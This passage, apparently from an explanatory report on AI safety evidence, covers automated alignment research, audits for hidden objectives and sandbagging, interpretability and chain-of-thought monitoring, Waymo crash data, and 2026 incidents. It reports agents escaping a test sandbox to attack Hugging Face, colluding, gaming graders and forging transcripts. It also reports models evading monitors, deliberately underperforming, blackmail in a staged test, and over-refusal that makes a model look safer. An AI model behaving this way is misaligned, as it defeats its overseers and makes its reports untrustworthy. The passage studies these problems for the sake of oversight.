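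Later training can also remove good effects. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated helpful AI with compassion for animals. This model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a version trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison was uneven, since the first model was trained on about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training, although nothing in those examples opposed compassion.

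### Ten failures and a team of automated researchers

AI systems can now look for remedies themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that fine-tuned models to reduce flattery, political bias and some kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. The largest experiment so far is in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026).

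Chen and colleagues gave the research to agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten failures. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their scores before trying again. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any of the test questions.

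The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A method that raises a model from 40% to 70% therefore closes half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the results, which punishes neglect of any one benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 1% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 54%, but the geometric mean is only 19%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The best methods scored as follows:

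| Failure | Example of the behaviour | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a score instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Saying under pressure what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
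| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Most methods trained a model partly on its own answers. The winning method against deception built on the fact that the small model knew the capital of Australia but would name the wrong city if someone offered it a tip or planted the error in a text. The agent created pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. It trained the model to continue from the true statement and correct the false one. It also included examples in which the model had to follow harmless formatting instructions, so that the model wouldn't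 learn to ignore everything a user added.

Chen and colleagues compared these results with 30 ideas from 28 people experienced in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method did better on all seven failures that the people addressed. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the comparison mostly shows the value of being able to try many ideas easily.

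### Whether the remedies held

Each failure also had a benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Finally, they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns while another grades the conversation. The trained models did better than the originals in nearly every comparison.

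The size of the improvement depended on the type of failure. On Petri's scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, the winning method against prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to the best possible score. The winning method against deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. The scales measure different things, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But a model that scores 5.7 for dishonesty still has a serious problem, which is not apparent from the benchmark figure. A mid-ranked method did as well as the winner on this audit.

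The remedies held up partly because the agents had to satisfy several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%). The method also closed 69% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, so that benchmark alone would not have exposed the weakness.

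The agents also found that a model looks safer if it refuses more. In a week-long experiment on a model with 32 billion parameters, the best acceptable method closed about 22% of the gap across ten failures combined. Another method closed 48%, but it made the model refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this problem and set up a check for it, but they would have had no check for a side effect that nobody foresaw.

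In a further experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to make an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 safer. The agent closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, using roughly 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full training closed 72% of it in the released version. However, the early version had already received some safety training, and the agent was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final score.

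A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step (a few attempts involved more than one kind of cheating). None of these attempts became a winning method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. In an earlier project at Anthropic, automated researchers also cheated in ways the project's designers did not anticipate.

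Nobody has yet tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment with compassion gives a reason to doubt that they do, though it used a different method.

### Whether anyone could say why they worked

People could read exactly what each method did, because every agent had to describe its data, procedure and reasons before seeing any result, and a second program checked the description against the code. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues also tried to find out which ingredients mattered by forbidding some of them:

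| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on any permitted data, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

The training in the third row adds a rule that keeps the model's word probabilities close to those of an unchanged copy of itself. This can, for example, teach the model to answer a leading question as the copy answers a neutral one. The best unrestricted method pushed the copy's internal activity away from flattery, then trained the model to imitate that copy. Freedom to invent data made little difference by itself, so most of the gain came from what the training rewarded. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once and tested only sycophancy.

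From this knowledge of the training process, a developer can learn which ingredient to keep, but not what changed inside the model or when the change will fail. The agent that devised the method against deception argued that the model would have to learn to respond to truth, because the paired prompts differed only in whether a statement was true. But the model could have reached the same winning score by learning something cruder, such as a list of common errors about capitals and currencies. The hidden benchmark and the audit make a mere list unlikely, because they used fresh scenarios. However, the weaker result in the audit suggests that the model may not have learned to respond to truth in general either.

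*Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that errors in automated research may be correlated, because the agents share weights, training data and assumptions. Its main concern is tasks that people can't easily grade, a difficulty that a benchmark partly avoids. In the August experiment, though, versions of Claude proposed the methods, reviewed the code and looked for cheating. At least in the audits of deception and prompt injection, Claude also posed the questions and graded the answers. If these versions all tend to miss the same kind of fault, it could pass every stage. People can still read the short papers and repeat the experiments, but with 1,601 methods they would have to choose which ones to check.

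## Audits with and without access to a model's internals

In most of these training experiments, the researchers knew which fault they were looking for. Someone deciding whether to approve a new model usually doesn't know this, so she needs an audit, an investigation of the model for harmful tendencies that nobody has described to her in advance. If one auditor can only talk to the model and another can also examine its internal activity, comparing their findings gives a rough idea of how much access to the internals helps.

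### A hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues reported the best-known experiment of this kind. They trained a fault into a language model, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the fault to find it.

The fault concerned reward models, programs that developers use during training to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Marks and colleagues wrote documents claiming that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on these documents. They then trained it to exploit most of the supposed preferences and to conceal why it did so. The model also began to act on preferences that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had apparently learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

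Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and internal activity and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it.

The successful teams had two advantages over the fourth, so the experiment can't show whether looking inside the model made the difference. They used sparse autoencoders, the tool behind Amodei's count of 30 million internal patterns, which splits a model's activity into parts that people can often recognise. They also searched the training data, which contained the documents about reward models. Anyone who found a large collection of documents about what reward models score highly would have most of the answer without knowing anything about the model's internal mechanism. Only one team lacked these advantages, so its failure could also have been bad luck.

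Training data may also be less useful in a real audit. Companies rarely show it to outsiders, and a fault that nobody planted may not leave such an obvious trace. The number sequences that passed misalignment from one model to another would have looked harmless to anyone who read them.

In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues had AI agents audit the same model. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

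### Fourteen hidden behaviours

A person can audit a model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat each audit with different tools. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. Half the versions learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, half with a weaker method and half with a stronger one.

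The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent never saw the training data, so these results isolate the value of the tools better than the experiment with four teams did.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
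| Many messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words the auditor has chosen | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, the automatic audit tool | 30.9% |
| Internal activity pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best methods, a second AI model wrote the prompts. None of them requires examining internal activity, though an ordinary chat window may not allow all of them.

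Sheshadri and colleagues tested five internal tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confessing, agents with an internal tool did nearly four percentage points worse than agents without one. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool, internal or otherwise, raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

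Extra information can make an auditor worse. Pushing the models' activity towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. In another case, a model faked solutions to impossible programming problems. A sparse autoencoder revealed patterns connected with the format of such problems, but the agent didn't recognise this evidence and went on asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Similarly, reading Caruana's pneumonia model helped only people who already knew that asthma was dangerous.

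Internal tools sometimes made a large difference. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts by conversation alone, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a program trained to describe internal activity in words. However, choosing the first words of the model's answers worked in 15. No internal tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's staff, while having that model write the user's messages exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 on another.

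These percentages are not estimates of how often a real audit would succeed. Ten guesses is generous, and a fault that researchers train in separately may be easier to find than one that develops gradually. A more capable auditor might also make better use of the internal tools. Still, the results make it hard to argue that access to a model's internals gives auditors a general advantage.

### Models that hide what they can do

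Overseers often decide how tightly to restrict a model by testing whether it can do something dangerous. A model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on the test, could end up with too few restrictions. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* whether auditors could catch such models.

One group of researchers prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they performed below their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did their best but had harmless quirks intended to mislead the auditors. A second group spent 160 person-hours auditing the models, using conversation, test transcripts and internal activity, and was right about only one. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three that weren't sandbagging. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three right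 answers on average.

The internal evidence was better than the transcripts but hard to use. The auditors had probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's activity. The probes correctly indicated that one model was sandbagging, but they also reacted to the harmless quirks, and the auditors couldn't tell which detections were correct. Given another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors identified the sandbagging model they had missed. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by labeling every model as sandbagging.

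Training was more useful as a remedy for sandbagging than as a test for it. After further training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models showed their full ability on that test. Honest models sometimes improved as well, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. But an overseer who wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether the model was hiding that ability. It may be possible to remove sandbagging without detecting it, as with the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues studied.

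This conclusion rests on very few models. Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance tied to a password may be easier to remove than underperformance that a model adopts for its own reasons. They also couldn't estimate how often auditors in general would succeed, because they had only one team.

### Words the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a new internal tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It lists words that a model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them.

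A model's activity at each of its layers is a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in the activity at one layer would affect the activity at the last layer, where the model chooses its words. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts, so that the result would reflect the model's general tendencies and not a single context:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

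Here *h*(layer) is the activity at the layer being examined, and *h*(final) is the activity at the last layer, at the same or a later position in the text. Multiplying *h*(layer) by *J* gives a rough prediction of what will reach the last layer. The model's final step turns this prediction into a score for every word, and the highest-scoring words form the list. The tool is called the Jacobian lens because a table of derivatives like *J* is a Jacobian.

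Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. When Claude has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it answers "8" without mentioning spiders, but the internal pattern for "spider" appears partway through its layers. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6", so it was using the pattern to work out its answer.

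An overseer might use the lens to check why a model passed a test. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down. Claude did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials, which suggests a rate below about one in 60 by the rule of three. But "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the list while Claude was reading the emails. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the patterns for these and similar words, Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials, or about one in 14.

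So the clean record depended partly on Claude recognising that the situation was staged. Someone who saw only the answers could have suspected this, especially since Claude often wrote that it was being tested, but the experiment gave an idea of how much it mattered. Claude still refused in most of the altered trials, usually on ethical grounds. Removing the patterns may have affected its judgement in other ways, so the figure of one in 14 is not an estimate of what Claude would do in a real office.

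Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-scoring words even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23, but never appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective. An auditor with this tool might have discovered the objective without seeing any training data. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to look for, while an auditor would have had to realise that they mattered in a list that also included "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

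The researchers also looked at successive versions of the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. On ordinary programming requests, its lists contained words such as "fake" and "secretly". These words were already common after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before anyone had rewarded it for cheating. It is unclear whether they were an early warning or reflected those documents rather than what the model was going to do.

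The lens also misses a lot. It only shows concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and the patterns it detects make up less than a tenth of the model's activity. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills like this seem to bypass the patterns that the lens detects, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that well-practised misbehaviour might do the same. Nanda has reproduced some of the findings on a model from outside Anthropic, so they are probably not unique to Claude.

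### What internal evidence is good for

Amodei thinks internal evidence is especially valuable for finding deception. He writes that looking for deception by talking to a model is a bit like asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it is obviously unreliable. Amodei hopes developers will eventually be able to give a model the equivalent of a brain scan.

Amodei compares this scan of a model's internals to a test set, the examples that developers keep out of training so they can check whether a model has learned anything general. Training may teach a model to behave well or only to appear to, and a scan that played no part in the training can help developers tell which. He therefore advises developers to be very hesitant about training a model to produce good scans, and not to consult the scan too often while they are still adjusting the training.

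Suppose the scan reveals a fault in a model, and the developer retrains the model until the scan is clear. If each attempt has a 20% chance of removing the fault and a 5% chance of only hiding it from the scan, one in five of the models that pass will still have the fault. Training directly on the scan's results probably makes hiding the fault more likely, which would raise that proportion.

Gurnee and colleagues trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it to ask it to reflect on its conduct. The model then behaved more honestly even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its lists. Removing the patterns for these words undid most of the improvement, so the training seems to have changed something that affects behaviour. But an auditor who sees "honest" in this model's list can no longer treat it as independent evidence of honesty.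 Developers may have to choose between using their knowledge of the mechanism to improve a model and reserving it for checking the model.

Nanda agrees that it may be harder for a model to fake its internal processes than its answers. But he argues that people have been much stricter about the weaknesses of behavioural tests than about those of interpretability. Current tools miss things, and there are no known correct answers to check their results against. Large models also seem to contain many odd rules for special cases, and it's hard to know how much of a model one has to explain before concluding that it contains nothing deceptive. Auditors can still learn something important by finding signs of deception, but they may have missed them if they find none.

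He therefore wants overseers to combine imperfect methods. An unreliable internal check is still useful if it makes different mistakes from the others. Probes take so little compute that they can run all the time, and overseers can follow up any alarm with a slower, more careful check. Auditors can also question many copies of a model separately and compare the answers, or set traps in which a deceptive model might reveal itself.

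The AuditBench results partly support him, because different methods found different faults. Across 64 attempts, the agent given Petri's conversations discovered 41 times that a model was deferring to mistaken users, compared with 17 times for the agent that could only talk to the model. But the first agent found another model's hidden concern for animal welfare only 37 times, compared with 60 for the second. The first agent also asked the models far fewer questions of its own. Overseers might therefore do better to give separate auditors different methods and compare their findings than to give one auditor every tool.

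Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical about tracing mechanisms. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following each molecule. An advanced model takes up terabytes, so compressing it into a paragraph that a person could hold in mind would shrink it about a billionfold. The explanation would leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often arise.

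They also think the field has a poor record. Some heat maps of the kind Durán and Jongsma distrusted hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the trained network with random numbers. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. In one case, the autoencoders did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

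Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty. Researchers can find such a pattern and strengthen or weaken it without knowing which parts of the network produce it. Hendrycks and Hiscott say this has already made models more honest and harder to manipulate, and conclude that people can make models safer without fully understanding the mechanism.

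Their conclusion seems right, since adding an honesty pattern roughly halved the misaligned answers of the model trained on risky financial data. The Jacobian lens also works with patterns spread across a whole layer and leaves most of the activity unexplained. But a pattern for honesty is also a simplification, so their objection about unusual cases applies to it too. In AuditBench, pushing the models towards honesty produced false confessions. This shows that strengthening something labelled "honesty" doesn't always yield honest answers, though it doesn't show that the technique makes models less safe.

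### Reading the chain of thought

Much of a model's chain of thought is in ordinary language, which makes it easier to examine than the model's internal activity. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, so on a hard task it usually has to write down intermediate steps and build on them. A person or another AI system can read these steps and may notice a harmful plan before the model carries it out. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says such monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

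A model's chain of thought gives only a partial view of its reasoning because, as the spider example shows, the model can take some steps without writing them down. Training can also make the chain of thought less informative. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on a model that wrote openly about cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised it for writing such things, it often stopped mentioning its intention but went on cheating. The penalty applied only to what the model wrote, so it could avoid the penalty without working honestly. Later that year, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-authored a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight.

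In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor in this way than the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as calling the decrease "substantial" and adds that it applied to answers of most lengths. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

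These results mostly show what Astra can do when someone asks it to evade monitoring. OpenAI also says that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often for Astra.

The two findings are hard to interpret together. If the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, they might have flagged Astra less often because it misbehaved less or because it wrote less about its misbehaviour. The number of flags would also have halved if Astra had misbehaved as often as earlier models but the monitors had caught it half as often. Other OpenAI tests found that Astra was better at staying within its authorised limits, so some of the improvement is probably real. But we can't tell how much from the number of flags without separately measuring how many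 cases the monitors miss. OpenAI concludes that it is important to develop ways of auditing models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

Future models may not need to write down as much of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which a network can pass its activity through the same layers several times, which lets it do more computation before it produces a word. The safety experts whom Fortune interviewed were less concerned about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Pachocki to lead the industry in setting a common standard for keeping chains of thought readable, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

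## The safety record of driverless cars and AI agents

Auditors examine a system before people rely on it, and once people do, overseers can also count how often it causes harm. Driverless cars now have a long record of this kind, but for AI agents there is so far mainly a list of incidents.

### Waymo's crashes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

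The second figure comes from very few crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 of these serious crashes, and Waymo's cars had about three. For a count of three, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8, so the real reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

The reduction also depends on the type of crash. These are Waymo's figures for the main types of crash with an injury:

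| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

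Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published the latest peer-reviewed version of this comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. They had submitted the paper to a journal but published it before review. Their main difficulty was that driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact to the government, while people often don't tell the police about a scraped bumper. They therefore read descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if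 the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

After removing incidents that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driver, 736 crashes remained. Of these, 159 were judged to be crashes that people would have reported, counting doubtful cases. Waymo cars without a driver were involved in 64 of those 159 over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

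In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind only twice, 91% below the human rate. Other vehicles hit them from behind 13 times, 40% below the human rate, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead by braking in time, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it. Some other types of crash were too rare for a useful comparison. There were only three crashes with cyclists, so Waymo's rate could have been anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times as high. The company's later count of injured cyclists is much more favourable.

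### Choosing the human drivers to compare with

Waymo builds its human baseline from police records and estimates of how far people drive in each county. The baseline leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. It varies widely by city. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its San Francisco cars have 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than San Francisco drivers, but only 66% fewer than Phoenix drivers.

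The company also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach police records and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Teoh and colleagues made no such correction and still found a large difference, so the assumption doesn't account for most of Waymo's advantage.

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that a car can crash less often than this average and still not be "safe". The average also includes people driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims that makes a fairer comparison, between Waymo and people driving the newest generation of cars. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property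 damage and 90% fewer for injury.

Injuries were lower partly because nobody was in the car in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so there were fewer people to hurt. They found no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance, with about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's cars have since been in at least one fatal crash, in January 2025, when a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. Waymo's total distance is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure was for a record without any deaths.

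### What is learned and what is engineered

Waymo's cars are only partly opaque. According to the company's public descriptions, neural networks recognise objects, predict how they will move and help plan the car's path. Engineers designed much of what surrounds these networks, including the combination of cameras, radar and laser sensors, the detailed maps, and the backup steering and brakes. Staff can send a car guidance remotely in ambiguous situations.

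Waymo also limits where its cars go. During the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, driverless cars did not use freeways, and none of Waymo's cities has much snow. Nearly half of the 64 crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo is restricting the network's inputs, as Carlsmith recommends, so a network that would drive badly in a blizzard may still be safe in Phoenix.

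It is hard to know how much of the safety record is due to the networks. Finding out would require measuring crash rates with the maps, backups or restrictions removed, which would be dangerous on public roads. The record therefore supports trust in the whole system, but it is much weaker evidence of how a learned driver would perform without these safeguards.

Waymo also had to decide to remove the human driver before it had any record of driving without one. It expanded gradually, from 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. A serious fault in 2020 would have affected few people, and each stage provided evidence for the next. Waymo says it approves each new version of its software through a safety case, then uses the crash record to check whether its approval process works.

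Some faults don't appear in crash rates. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets. A few confused human drivers would hardly have disrupted traffic, but Waymo's cars shared the same software, so many of them got stuck at the same time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. The test environment was meant to have no open connection to the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do. The agents escaped the environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's production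 system, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI invited two outside groups to investigate: Redwood Research and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

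The trouble began because some tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. However, they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also check how they got the answer, so they spent the following days trying to fool it. OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, and the agents could have passed by just handing in their answers.

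METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the tasks. METR thinks some were, but considers this a less important motive. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help their "peers".

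OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before this. In May, agents in training had left notes for one another and reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym test, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents overloaded the software store they were using to communicate. OpenAI found that somebody had taken control of the store, closed the gaps it knew about, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

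People could see these signs without understanding how the models work internally. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the messages. In hindsight, it thinks some of the early signals could have led it to act sooner. An overseer who relies on observed behaviour also needs somebody to decide in advance which observations will stop a test.

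### Other tests that reached real targets

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in the same month. It gave agents security challenges in 122 runs, and in ten of these the agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, an agent offered code to the maintainer of a piece of software, who rejected it. The Institute considered this the clearest example it had seen of an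 agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. It found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

The conditions of the test partly explain the result. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the Institute gave the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters. Out-Law adds that the Institute had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. A company could easily change all these conditions, and an agent given clear limits might have respected them.

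Clear limits may not be enough for every model, though. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Behavioural tests were enough for OpenAI to stop the release without first explaining the fault.

Decisions like this also affect what people can learn from the record of released models. Suppose a developer trains ten models, finds that two are dangerous and releases the other eight, which cause no harm. Users see eight successes out of eight, although the training produced a safe model only eight times out of ten.

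### What the investigators had to go on

Hugging Face used computer logs to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events before it knew which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Logs like these can show what an intruder did and in what order, but investigators have to infer its purpose. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be finding out what it could do.

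OpenAI and METR could also read what the agents had written while they worked. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the chain of thought, and the messages on the board. It learned from these about the imaginary grader, which nobody could have guessed from the list of stolen files. OpenAI based its explanation on reasoning text, actions and final outputs. Neither investigation based its explanation on the models' internal activity.

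The transcripts were not entirely reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases that METR noticed were small experiments and easy to spot, but skilful forgery would be harder to find. Although the agents were trying to mislead the grader and did not seem to be thinking of human readers, their forgeries could still have misled a human investigator.

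There was also far too much text for three people to read in six days. METR gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out about 5% of the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One described a malicious software change without making clear that it was malicious. METR says it can't rule out that the agents sometimes misled it on purpose.

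OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. This explanation fits the evidence, but the best way to check it would be to repeat the tests with one of these factors removed. METR couldn't do so because OpenAI did not let anyone query the main model. The agreed scope of METR's investigation also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, which matters most for preventing a recurrence.

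### The missing denominator

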